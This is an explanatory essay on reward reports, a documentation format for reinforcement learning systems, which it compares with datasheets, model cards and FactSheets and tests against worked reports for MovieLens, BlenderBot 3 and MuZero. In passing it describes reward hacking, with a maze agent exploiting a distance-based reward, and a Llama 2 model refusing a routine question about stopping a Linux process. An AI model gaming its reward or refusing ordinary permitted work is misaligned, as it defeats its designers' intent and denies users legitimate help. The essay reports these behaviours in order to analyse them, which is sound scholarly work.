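# Reward reports and changelogs for reinforcement learning systems, and how well they fit model-generated training environments

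## Reinforcement learning and the documents that came before reward reports

A reward report is a six-part document that records a learning system's objective, the feedback the system receives, the design choices behind it and every later revision. Its authors keep updating it while the system is in use. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert, Sarah Dean, Tom Zick and Aaron Snoswell proposed the format in 2022 for recommenders, traffic controllers and similar systems. They took the idea of standard documentation from earlier work on datasets, models and AI services. Their vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting, receiving a score and adjusting.

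### The terms, with a thermostat as the example

In supervised learning, a model trains on examples paired with the right answers and learns to predict the answers for new examples. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), the white paper that introduced reward reports, illustrates the difference with a video app. A supervised model estimates how long somebody will watch a given video, while a reinforcement learning system picks the next video, records what the viewer does, and picks again, to maximize total watch time.

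A thermostat that learns to heat a house has all the parts of a reinforcement learning system. The *agent* is the program that makes decisions. The *environment* is what the agent acts on, including the furnace, the rooms, the weather and the occupants. At each step, which might be an hour, the agent receives an *observation*, such as the hallway temperature and the time of day. The *state* is the fuller set of facts that affect the next hour, including the heat stored in the walls and whether anyone is home. A hallway sensor doesn't measure many of these facts. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as switching the furnace on or off. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on observations. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The *time horizon* is how many steps ahead the agent counts rewards.

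Designers choose the states, observations, actions, rewards and horizon, which make up the *specification* of the task. The specification does not include how the house responds. Researchers describe that with a transition function, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action. They usually assume that the present state holds everything relevant to what comes next, and they call a task of this kind a Markov decision process. Some agents estimate the transition function and plan with it, while others learn a policy directly without modeling the house.

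An ordinary thermostat has a policy too, such as switching on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Gilbert and colleagues note that nobody calls this reinforcement learning, because an expert set the parameters of the rule. In the learning version, an algorithm sets them from the record of what happened when the thermostat tried different actions. It may start the furnace at five o'clock one day and at six the next, and compare the results. It has to balance trying new timings with using the best one found so far. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a "smart" thermostat that analyzes past temperatures and heats more aggressively in the winter months.

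The agent's aim is the total reward over the whole horizon, and designers commonly make near rewards count for more than distant ones. They do so with a discount rate, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γⁿ·rₙ

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and n is the last step within the horizon. G is the cumulative discounted reward, or discounted return.

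Suppose the designers of the thermostat award 3 points for each hour in which somebody is home and the house is warm, and take off 1 point for each hour the furnace runs. The house is cold and needs an hour to warm up, and then needs the furnace to stay warm. The family will be back in an hour. With γ at 0.9 and a horizon of three hours, the two obvious plans come out like this:

Heat now: −1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.42

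Wait for the family: 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 2 = 0.72

So the better policy heats an empty house. If γ is lowered to 0.3, heating at once is worth −0.22, waiting for the family is worth −0.12, and leaving the furnace off all evening is worth 0, so the best policy never heats the house, even when the family is home. A horizon of one hour has the same effect, because running the furnace from a cold start always loses a point within the hour and never gains one. The reward is unchanged in both cases, so explaining why the house is cold requires a record of the discount rate and the horizon as well as the scoring rule.

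Designers can also get the scoring rule itself wrong. *Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a designer who wants an agent to find its way through a maze and sets the reward at minus the squared distance to the goal, so that closer is always better. The agent learns to walk around the outside of the maze, which scores well under the formula without any software malfunction. The white paper also uses the colloquial name "King Midas problem", after the king who got exactly what he asked for. The mistake is easy to see in a maze because everybody knows what the designer meant. It is harder to see when what people want, such as enjoyment of a video, is hard to measure and the designer has to reward a stand-in like watch time.

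### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

Three proposals for documenting machine learning came out in 2018, and each covers a different object.

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a set of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and cleaned it, what it is and is not suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. They wanted people to answer the questions by hand because automatic documentation, they wrote, would run counter to the purpose of making creators think about what they were doing. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still treats the format as the standard to build on and proposes only a few extra questions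 about security.

A model card does a similar job for a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page record of the model's intended uses and its measured performance, broken down by characteristics such as age, sex or skin type. IBM Research's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) cover an AI service, which may combine several models behind one interface. They are modelled on suppliers' declarations that a product meets a standard, and include items on purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (where the data and models came from and how they have changed).

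All three describe their object at one point in time. Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not a tool for version tracking, and that a dataset's creators should write an updated datasheet when it changes. They concede that the questions and workflow would need to change for data that changes very frequently, and suggest, for instance, recording the number of instances per second instead of the total.

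Mitchell and colleagues reached a similar position through one of their two worked examples, a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version performed poorly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth version treated such terms much more evenly. They printed both sets of results on one card and concluded that developers should update the card with each new release. Readers can use such cards to compare releases, but the template leaves little room for describing what happened between them.

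Arnold and colleagues went furthest in recording change over time. Under their scheme, any change to a service prompts a new version of its FactSheet, and the old versions remain unchanged as "a series of immutable artifacts". They also ask, as part of lineage, how many times the developers retrained the service, on what data, what feedback the service received, and what triggered each retraining.

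When Gilbert and his co-authors introduced reward reports, they argued that existing documentation reflected a static view of machine learning and left feedback and performance after release unexamined. That is a fair description of datasheets and model cards, but somewhat unfair to FactSheets, which already included questions about retraining and its triggers. Unlike any of these earlier formats, reward reports centre on the objective, recording what the designers chose to optimize, why they chose it, and whether the choice still looks right once the system has been running for a while.

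### From a white paper to a conference paper

The proposal has gone through several versions that differ in emphasis. The February 2022 white paper, by Gilbert, Dean, Zick and Lambert, came from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a post on his blog Interconnects, Lambert described it as a joint project of the center and a group called Graduates for Engaged and Extended Scholarship in Engineering.

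*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports: Charting Public Policy for Reinforcement Learning Systems* is written for trade and commerce regulators, standards agencies and civil society organizations. It examines social media recommendation, vehicle fleets and the electricity grid, and looks to antitrust, liability and administrative law for ways to limit what a company may optimize. The paper proposes reward reports to make such limits workable, because a regulator or a court cannot judge a design choice that nobody wrote down. In each report, the designer should state which kinds of feedback the system takes in, which metrics the team considered, why the chosen states, actions and rewards seemed appropriate, and under what conditions the report will be revised. The paper calls for these reports to become part of external oversight wherever safety is critical. It also expresses the hope that algorithm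 designers will in time hold a position like that of civil engineers, with credentials certified by public authorities.

On 22 April 2022 the group posted a preprint, Gilbert (2022), *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, with Snoswell as a fifth author. It focuses more on the reward report itself than on the law. In May, Lambert and colleagues summarized the paper for a wider audience, pointed to a template and some worked examples, and invited researchers to an "un-workshop" at Brown University on 11 June, where participants would write reports themselves. They hoped that others would refine the contents. On the project's website, Reward Reports, the group acknowledged that many questions remained about how well the framework would suit different applications.

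A workshop version, the poster *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, followed at a 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) workshop on responsible decision making in dynamic environments. Its abstract still opens with the need for a dynamic approach "towards equity and access".

The March 2023 revision of the paper has a new main example, BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, some months after the first preprint. It moves the earlier examples, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic simulation, to the appendix. The revised abstract drops the phrase about equity and access. It also changes "deployed learning systems" to "deployed and iteratively updated learning systems", the wording used in the abstract of the published version, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). That version appeared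 in the proceedings of the 2023 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which met in Montréal from 8 to 10 August.

The added words widen the scope of the idea. A chatbot's parameters may stay fixed for months while people use it. Its developers then collect the conversations, retrain the model and release it again, so people carry out part of the loop of action, score and adjustment. The white paper had already allowed for this with the term "human-driven RL", which means that a company that keeps adjusting an algorithm toward some measure does by hand what a reinforcement learning agent does automatically. On this reading, a reward report suits many systems that engineers would not usually call reinforcement learning.

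In all these versions, somebody can answer the questions. The white paper's glossary uses "environment" and "specification" as near synonyms, and describes the environment as something "the designer has defined". The designer also supplies the reward, which may be a direct measurement such as watch time, a combination of measurements such as lane position and fuel use, or a learned model. The white paper therefore allows for rewards that nobody writes by hand. In its example, a self-driving car learns to imitate earlier trajectories, but a person still picks the recordings and can explain the choice.

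In some training today, even that person is missing. One model writes the tasks and simulated worlds in which another model practises, and sometimes a third model scores the work, so the people in charge may never have read most of what their system learned from. Which parts of a reward report could they still fill in truthfully, and what would they have to record in place of the rest?

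## Why objectives and feedback need their own record

The simplest alternative to a reward report is to issue a new model card each time the model changes. Gilbert and colleagues considered this in the conference paper and gave three reasons why it would not be enough to hold developers accountable.

A system's effects keep changing after release, which is one reason to record its objectives and feedback separately. In Los Gatos, California, navigation apps sent drivers along shortcuts through suburban streets. The shortcuts were quick until enough drivers followed the apps' advice to clog them. A model card could have listed accurate travel times for those streets, but the times would have gone out of date as soon as drivers acted on them. Updates also change a system's effects. Developers may spend months reducing a harm to one group of users, and the next version may bring it back.

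Model cards also have no place for designers to record why they chose a particular learning algorithm, what they expect of it, and what evidence would count against those expectations. Suppose the makers of a video app write, before release, that they expect longer watch time to go with higher satisfaction, and that they will drop watch time as a target if surveys show otherwise. If the survey scores then fall, everyone can see that the design has failed by the standard its makers set. Without that record, the team could just as easily blame the survey.

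Finally, outside users often reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that software uses to send it requests. The company can switch models without changing the commands, so a business that read one model's card may unknowingly be using another.

In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues had divided a machine learning task into the data, the model and the optimization problem. Datasheets cover the data and model cards cover the model, which leaves the optimization problem undocumented. Gilbert and colleagues also argued that a model card suits a component that engineers can move between products, such as a face detector. In their view, a reinforcement learning system responds to so much of its surroundings that each deployment needs its own record.

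### Control, behavior and exogenous feedback

Much of the argument depends on the meaning of "feedback", which here covers more than user comments. Gilbert and colleagues use the word for three processes, all of which occur in the video app. Researchers write the app's policy as π and its parameters as θ (theta). The parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how the policy responds to each observation.

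*Control feedback* runs between the agent and its environment while θ stays fixed. The app observes that a viewer has skipped two cooking videos, so it plays a football video. She watches to the end, and it plays another. Each choice depends on how she responded to the last one, but the rule for choosing stays the same. Even a hand-written rule, such as "play recent videos on the topic this viewer most often finishes", produces control feedback.

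*Behavior feedback* changes θ. The app compares the watch time that followed different choices and adjusts its parameters to make the more successful choices more likely. A month later, a viewer with exactly the same history may get a different video. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues called this feedback channel "explore-exploit", after the balance between trying new actions and repeating proven ones. In the conference paper, they renamed it "policy-reward" and included cases where developers update a deployed model with new weights. The new name fits those cases better because a developer can retrain a model that never explores.

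*Exogenous feedback* changes the domain around the system. Video makers notice what the app recommends and turn to outrage and conspiracy to get attention. The available videos then differ from the ones the policy learned from, partly because of the app. Engineers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives. If people watch more videos in winter, that is distribution shift but not exogenous feedback, because the app did not cause the change.

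Gilbert and colleagues link each kind of feedback to a channel, to a type of change and to the part of the specification where the designer has most influence over it:

| Feedback | Channel | Type of change | Part of the specification | In the video app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Agent and environment | Reaction | Actions | Picking the next video from the viewing history |
| Behavior | Policy and reward | Evaluation | Rewards | Adjusting the policy toward longer watch time |
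| Exogenous | Environment and domain | Drift | States and observations | Video makers changing what they produce |

The last pairing is the least obvious. States and observations determine what the system can register, so an app that observes only views and skips cannot detect that video makers have changed their habits. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that a designer could, in practice, bring such changes inside the system by collecting more data and planning further ahead, since the observations would have to be rich enough and the horizon long enough to predict how a whole industry will respond. They conclude that some exogenous feedback is unavoidable and that nobody can write a complete specification in advance. This is the strongest part of their case for a document that people revisit, because it applies even to careful, well-intentioned designers.

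### Four design choices and their risks

The white paper breaks the designer's work into four choices and names a typical risk for each. Most of its examples come from traffic.

*Scoping the horizon* means deciding how far the agent sees and plans. An autonomous car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which wears out the brakes and makes other drivers nervous. With too long a horizon, it may crawl along well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a busy junction miles ahead. Gilbert and colleagues name the risk here as *inappropriate flow*, an idea from Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy, in which information passes between people or institutions in ways that violate the domain's norms. Planning further ahead requires more data about more people. For instance, some researchers have lengthened a recommender's horizon to account for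 whether content creators stay on the platform, which requires tracking creators as well as viewers. The braking car illustrates a badly chosen horizon well, but it has little to do with the flow of information.

*Defining rewards* brings the risk of *reward hacking*, as with the agent that walked around the maze. Besides being unable to measure what they want, designers often find that the natural reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn from, as when a car earns a reward only after a whole trip without an accident. Adding rewards along the way helps the agent learn, but each one is another proxy that the agent can satisfy without doing the task properly.

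Gilbert and colleagues use washing dishes to show that the choice is not only technical. A designer can pick a measurable stand-in for "clean dish" and let the agent find its own method, much as an engineer designs a dishwasher, and the sink, towels and counter may all end up with new uses. Or the designer can teach the agent the existing routine, as a parent teaches a child, and leave the kitchen as it was. Engineers can test a reward with an ablation study, removing one term at a time and watching how the behavior changes. This may reveal which term the agent is exploiting, but it can also leave several workable rewards that reflect different ideas of the designer's job. The white paper therefore recommends recording the rejected metrics too.

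*Pruning information* means limiting what the agent observes so that it learns faster or more reliably. Tesla chose to run its Autopilot driving software on cameras alone, while Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Gilbert and colleagues complain that Tesla published nothing on how the change affected, for example, following distance, so outsiders could not judge it. They warn of *regulatory capture*, a term that normally describes a public agency that has come to serve the firms it oversees, but they use it for a less direct effect. Suppose a fleet of autonomous cars handles four-way stops using only its distance from other vehicles, ignoring a pedestrian's gaze or a driver's wave. If the fleet grows large enough to dominate a city's traffic, the authorities may find it easier to redesign the streets around its sensors than to demand better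 ones. The white paper quotes Andrew Ng, then on the board of the self-driving company drive.ai, who suggested asking people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building cars that could cope with rare behavior.

Training multiple agents in one environment raises the problem of Goodhart's law, which the white paper defines as the tendency of control over a metric to backfire once others learn to respond to it. Agents that learn together can adapt to one another faster than a regulator can step in. The white paper's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to each other's strategies and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the market. Gilbert and colleagues ask designers of such systems to show that several learning agents do better than a conventional approach, to keep losses from spreading, and to specify the number, types and range of the simulated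 environments so that regulators can check the learned behavior. They concede that the theory of the time could not fully explain how the agents take in each other's policies.

The four pairs are a useful checklist but a loose theory. The white paper's appendix illustrates Goodhart's law with clickbait, which spread after social media companies began ranking posts by predicted clicks, and this doesn't require training multiple agents. Most of the other examples are hypothetical. The documented harms in the white paper, such as YouTube's promotion of disturbing children's videos, come from platforms that, according to the white paper, relied largely on static machine learning. These harms are therefore evidence about reinforcement learning only if those platforms also count as learning from the results of their actions.

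### Reading a retrained system as reinforcement learning

Gilbert and colleagues argue that deployed supervised models can count as reinforcement learning systems. A company deploys a supervised model in order to act on its predictions, and the same predictions lead to different actions under different objectives. For example, a platform that wants long comments will promote different posts from one that wants likes. Many companies also retrain the model on data collected while it was in use. A system that combines action, an objective and adaptation has the main ingredients of reinforcement learning.

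They cite predictive policing as a case where adaptation makes biased data worse, and the example shows why the reading matters. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but last year's records show 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. A model trained on those records splits the city's 100 patrols 60 to 40. If every patrol makes one arrest, this year's records will again show 60 and 40. Retraining on fresh data leaves the mistake in place, and the model's predictions match the new data perfectly. If the police send the first district more than its proportional share of patrols, the gap in recorded arrests widens every year.

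The white paper's appendix connects such cases to research on performative prediction, in which the population a model describes depends on the model in use. Ordinary supervised learning looks for the parameters θ that best fit a fixed set of data. Here the data depend on θ, so we can write them as D(θ). After releasing a model with parameters θ₁, the developer collects D(θ₁), fits θ₂ to it, releases θ₂, and repeats the process. Gilbert and colleagues describe this in reinforcement learning terms, where the population is the state, releasing parameters is the action, the retraining rule is the policy, and the error on the new population supplies the reward. They warn that success in this setting means making people highly predictable, which may not be what anybody wanted.

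A dialogue agent, meaning a chatbot built on a large language model, contains two such loops. Within one conversation, the state is the text so far, the observation is the part of that text the model can take in at once, the action is the reply, and the user's next message moves the conversation to a new state. The other, slower loop is release and retraining. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI designed and evaluated differently as it integrated them with ChatGPT.

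*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) takes the same view. It argues that whenever a system takes in data from its environment for a purpose its designers have set, it is useful to treat the system's actions over time as reinforcement learning. It says documentation should then focus on the objectives and on how designers collect and use feedback, and gives reward reports as one example.

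### Could a versioned model card do the same work?

The three reasons against a series of model cards are weaker than they first appear. Developers can revise the card more often if effects change, and add questions about the designers' reasons if the card leaves them out. Mitchell and colleagues already wanted a new card with each release, and FactSheets asked what had triggered each retraining. If a developer swaps the model behind a fixed interface without announcing it, a reward report on a website gives users no more warning than a model card would. A version number in every API response would help them more than either document.

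The best reply is that a model card describes a model, not the system that uses it. Gilbert and colleagues note that identical traffic models will suggest different routes depending on whether the system minimizes travel time or fuel. The model's card could be identical in both cases, however often its owners revised it, because the difference lies in how someone chose to use the predictions. In the policing example, a card would even show excellent accuracy on the latest data. One model can also serve many products, each with its own users and exogenous feedback, and a single card cannot cover them all.

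A reader also can't work backward from test scores to the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to tune a chatbot, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. *The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, argues that the reward model, the trained chatbot and developers' tests of it are numerically decoupled, so a rise in one does not guarantee a rise in another. Reward models typically agree with people on at most 60 to 75 percent of the comparisons held back for testing. Training against such a rough stand-in has produced chatbots with odd habits. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position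 paper that draws on other people's studies, and Lambert also helped to propose reward reports, so it isn't independent support for them, though the mismatch does not depend on anyone's view of documentation.

The white paper classes model cards and datasheets as *ex post* documents (written once the model or data exist), and reward reports as both *ex ante* (written beforehand) and *ex post*. The *ex ante* part matters because a team that has seen its results can no longer honestly reconstruct what it expected, whereas it can recover test scores at any time by rerunning the tests.

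The argument shows that each deployment needs a dated record of its objective, its feedback and its designers' expectations, and that test results cannot replace this record. It does not show that the record has to be a separate document, since a model card that included all these fields for every deployment would effectively be a reward report.

### Does the argument cover too much?

If retrained predictors count as reinforcement learning, the category seems to exclude very little. Formally, supervised learning is reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward and a horizon of one step. Gilbert and colleagues even wrote a reward report for MovieLens, a recommender that ranks films mainly by predicted rating. They acknowledge in the report that, with a horizon of one, the system accounts for none of the changes in films, users or tastes. A skeptic could reply that a system without planning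 or any model of its own effects shares only vocabulary with a game-playing agent. By the same logic, a weather model that its owners retrain every month would need a reward report too.

But a horizon of one is a design choice. When a system ignores the effects of its actions, those effects still occur, and all of them become exogenous feedback. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues therefore ask the designers of such systems to explain why ignoring the effects is acceptable and how they will watch for problems. They also point out that a short horizon can be the safer option, because an algorithm that never plans ahead can't plan how to manipulate its users.

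Excluding one-step systems would also exclude most chatbots. Lambert and Calandra note that RLHF treats the whole answer as a single action, and the task ends once the reward model scores it. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, in which the agent acts once in each situation and its action doesn't affect the next situation. It would be strange to exempt a chatbot's reward from documentation just because the chatbot answers one prompt at a time during training.

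A better boundary is whether a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. That includes the film recommender, since people can only rate films the site has shown them, but not the weather model, because forecasts don't change the weather. Gilbert and colleagues similarly write that reward reports will be most useful where a system is data-driven and its actions have clear and automatic results. By that standard, many programs that schedule school buses don't qualify, because they don't learn from data. Software that recommends treatments to doctors is a borderline case, since the doctor makes the final decision. That decision can depend on details that a record of rewards would miss. Gilbert and colleagues cite a study in which doctors were more likely to accept a wrong recommendation when a paragraph of reasoning came with it.

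## The six parts of a reward report and four completed examples

Gilbert and colleagues' template has 26 fields in six parts, each field with one or more questions for the designer. They filled it in for four systems. MovieLens is a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. BlenderBot 3 is Meta's 2022 chatbot, and MuZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. The fourth is a hypothetical learned policy meant to break up stop-and-go traffic by advising self-driving cars near a freeway exit in Oakland, California. Gilbert and colleagues invented its deployment history to show a report going through several revisions.

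### System details

The opening part covers who runs the system, when its reward applies, whom to contact and where to read more. The date refers to the period when a reward is in force, not to the model's release, so a video app that switches its reward from watch time to survey scores should record a new date even if nothing else changes.

Designers should also state who filled in the report. Gilbert and colleagues did not do this in their own examples, where the owner field names only the developers and operators. Someone who found the BlenderBot report on its own could think Meta wrote it, when Gilbert and colleagues wrote it with help from Meta's team. The researchers could find no single contact address for the chatbot.

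### Optimization intent

In the *goal of reinforcement*, the designer states plainly what the system is for, how far ahead it plans, and why it needs to learn. The designer also compares learning with alternatives such as a fixed model or a hand-written rule. Gilbert and colleagues say MovieLens needs to learn because nobody could write down each user's taste by hand, and because repeated retraining lets the model keep up with new films and changing preferences.

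Their answer for BlenderBot 3 is weaker, through no fault of theirs. They list three possible goals, any of which they say might take priority after release: to keep up a conversation in real time, to take in user feedback over time, and to combine the two in a way Meta can sustain within its safety limits. The goals can conflict, since a chatbot that learns quickly from its users also learns quickly from hostile ones. Unless the designer ranks the goals, almost any outcome will satisfy one of them.

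The next two fields separate *performance metrics* from *oversight metrics*. Performance metrics include everything in the reward and anything else the designers use to tune the system. If a team trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best survey score, it is optimizing the survey score, even if the score isn't in the reward. Oversight metrics are quantities that people monitor but leave out of the reward, and the designer explains why they matter and why they are left out. The separation follows from Goodhart's law, because a number that a team optimizes soon stops being independent evidence of how the system is doing.

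In the MovieLens example, the performance metrics are predicted rating, popularity, and the offline measures its researchers use to compare models, such as prediction error and the diversity of the recommended list. The oversight metrics are counts of users, films, ratings and logins.

The BlenderBot report doesn't clearly separate the chatbot's reward from restrictions on its output. Gilbert and colleagues list the chatbot's safety classifiers under performance and the percentage of unsafe messages under oversight, then describe the whole reward as minimizing safety risk. That doesn't match *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which says Meta's researchers trained the chatbot mostly on example dialogues, including some about recovering from unsafe remarks, and added a separate classifier as a final check on each message. When the classifier flags a reply, the user sees an abrupt change of subject instead.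 This restricts what the chatbot may say, but it doesn't reward the chatbot for safe answers.

For *known failure modes*, the designer describes earlier cases of reward hacking or similar misalignment "in the domain at stake" and explains how the system avoids them. Because this covers the whole domain, a new video app should discuss the outrage and clickbait that spread on older platforms, even before it has any users. In the MuZero report, Gilbert and colleagues describe a 2016 game that AlphaGo, a predecessor, lost after overlooking an unusual move by the Go champion Lee Sedol. This is a useful warning about unfamiliar positions, but it isn't reward hacking, because AlphaGo had the right objective and planned badly.

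The MovieLens report lists no known failures and notes that users can search for films even when the predictions are wrong. But it also acknowledges that the site's data is too coarse to show how the site affects users. For example, the data records when someone entered a rating but not when they watched the film. The lack of known failures is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

### Institutional interface

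This part covers the system's relations with people and organizations. Its *deployment agency* field is for listing the roles the system takes over from somebody else. For a video app, a good answer might be that it does part of a television scheduler's work. Gilbert and colleagues name only Meta AI for BlenderBot 3, and for MuZero they list AlphaGo's public matches. They designed the template and still seem to have misread the field's label, so other teams probably will too.

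The *stakeholders* field covers whose interests the system affects and whose the designer has left out. The MovieLens report excludes film producers on the grounds that the site is too small to influence studios. This is a good exclusion because later readers can check the reason against the site's size.

The remaining fields cover explanations and recourse, or whether people can understand a decision and contest it. A BlenderBot user can click on a message to see whether the chatbot searched the web, what it searched for and which text it used. But the only direct way to object is to vote the message down. MovieLens users can correct their ratings or switch to a different recommender model. Gilbert and colleagues also list "computation footprint" in their summary of this part, but the template has no question about it.

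### Implementation

Seven fields cover the engineering: the reward, the environment, measurement, the algorithm, the flow of data, limitations, and "engineering tricks", which are details that have a surprisingly strong effect on performance. Gilbert and colleagues want this much detail because small changes to a reinforcement learning system can substantially change its behavior.

Under *reward details*, the designer explains where each term came from and how the terms got their weights. MovieLens ranks each film for each user by this score:

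0.9 × rank(predicted rating) + 0.1 × rank(recent popularity)

The predicted rating is the model's estimate of how the user would rate the film, and recent popularity is the number of ratings the film received in the past ten days. The rank function rescales each quantity across the whole catalogue, so that the highest film gets 1 and the lowest gets 0. Suppose a user would probably like film A slightly more than film B, but B is much more popular this week:

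| | Rank of predicted rating | Rank of popularity | Score by rating alone | Score with popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| Film B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.890 |

Until version 4.0, in November 2014, only the predicted rating counted, so A would have come first. The popularity term now puts B first. Its effect is limited, because going from least to most popular gains a film only 0.1, enough to offset a gap of at most about 0.11 in the rank of predicted rating.

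This is the most precise answer in the three reports on real systems, but it still leaves gaps. Gilbert and colleagues justify the blend by citing "empirical evidence that it improves user satisfaction", but they give no figure. They also don't make clear whether the rank depends on a film's position in a sorted list or on the size of the underlying number. If the most popular film received 100 ratings and another received 20, the second film might score 0.2 by size but close to 1 by position, since most of the 30,000 films probably received very few ratings in those ten days. A team rebuilding the system from the report could therefore get a different order.

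The popularity term also creates a feedback loop that the report misses. The films that the site shows collect more ratings, which raise their popularity and move them up the list. In *environment details*, Gilbert and colleagues do not count popularity among the things that vary. Their changelog entry for version 4.0 mentions a new interface and a choice of recommender models but not the change to the reward, which appears only in the list of performance metrics.

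In the environment field, the designer describes the states, observations and actions, and separates the changes that the system takes into account from those it treats as drift. For MovieLens, an action is an ordered page of ten films, and the observations are search terms and dated ratings. For BlenderBot 3, the entry states only that the chatbot runs online and on personal computers, with no known way to connect it to other software. A fuller entry would have covered the users, and *BlenderBot 3* includes relevant data. Crowdworkers judged 31 percent of the users' messages to be bad, and classed 42 percent of those as rude or inappropriate.

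Rude users also matter for *data flow*, where the designer explains how the system collects data, filters it and uses it for retraining. *BlenderBot 3* summarizes a test of learning from hostile feedback. The error rate was 4 percent after ordinary training on data from cooperative users and 31 percent when half the users were trolls. The best filter, which judged each user's record as well as individual messages, reduced the latter to 12 percent. The choice of filter can therefore affect what the chatbot learns as much as a change of reward. Gilbert and colleagues could not find out how Meta would weigh user feedback against paid labels, or how it would update the filter once trolls learned to evade it, so they listed both as open questions.

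### Evaluation and maintenance

The evaluation part covers how the designers tested the system, what they found, what standards it had to meet, and how far the tests can be trusted. Only the BlenderBot report has much detail under *evaluation validity*, the field for that last question. A strong answer identifies a specific difference between the tests and real use and explains which way it would bias the results.

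Gilbert and colleagues do this with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users of the largest version (175 billion parameters) liked only 4 percent of its messages and rarely disliked any. The researchers reason that people may vote only on the very best and very worst replies, so the chatbot could be far less helpful than its votes indicate. Meta planned to train on this feedback, so gaps in it would also limit later improvement.

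In *BlenderBot 3*, about 370 of 9,197 messages received a like and 275 a dislike, which leaves some 8,550, or 93 percent, with no vote. If one in twenty of these was bad, there would be about 700 bad messages instead of 275. Meta's researchers checked the votes on a smaller version, and crowdworkers agreed with 70 percent of the likes and 79 percent of the dislikes. But that check covered only messages that somebody had voted on. It also counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which makes agreement with dislikes easier to reach.

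*Performance standards* are missing from all three reports on real systems. The MovieLens and MuZero entries read "N/A", and the BlenderBot entry describes several safety and bias tests but gives no pass mark for any of them.

System maintenance, the final part, covers how often the designers will revisit the report, which events will prompt an extra revision, and the changelog. For BlenderBot 3, Gilbert and colleagues could say only that Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the model. Meta's researchers had promised new versions trained on users' conversations, without giving dates. In June 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* introduced one, BlenderBot 3x. Human evaluators rated it above BlenderBot 3, though its conversations still showed problems. The published changelog ends in January 2023 with a note that nothing had changed.

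### What the MuZero report leaves out

MuZero is the only one of the four that trains with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what happens next. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with a simulator that contained the rules of the game. MuZero plans without one, as *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* explains (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). One part of the network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a set of numbers. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move in a board game, MuZero runs 800 imagined lines of play through this model. It then plays a move in the actual game, and the results train all three parts together. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*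 (2026) still uses MuZero as its example of a world model built for planning.

Gilbert and colleagues write in the transparency field that MuZero's model of the game is not accessible to engineers or outsiders. This fairly describes the system DeepMind built, since nothing in the training requires the hidden state to resemble a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules" that make its planning most accurate. But the opacity was partly a design choice. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested a version of MuZero that also learned to reconstruct what it observed. Its model was slightly more accurate, and its behavior was much the same. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) interpreted the hidden states after training and found that the predictions get worse over longer simulations, although the planning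 corrects for many of the errors. A designer could have recorded the decision not to reconstruct observations, and the reason for it, without being able to interpret the hidden states.

The entry under *evaluation environment* reads, "For games, the simulator is reality so evaluation is matched to training." This is true of Go itself, which is fully defined by its rules, but not of the learned model in which MuZero plans. There, the program rules out illegal moves only at the first step of an imagined line, and the line can continue past the end of the game. In tests by Schrittwieser and colleagues, the learned model did as well as a perfect simulator at Go, even with a hundred times more thinking time than in training. On Atari games, extra planning stopped helping at about 100 simulations, which they tentatively attributed to errors in the model. The report covers the game but has no entry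 for the model's accuracy.

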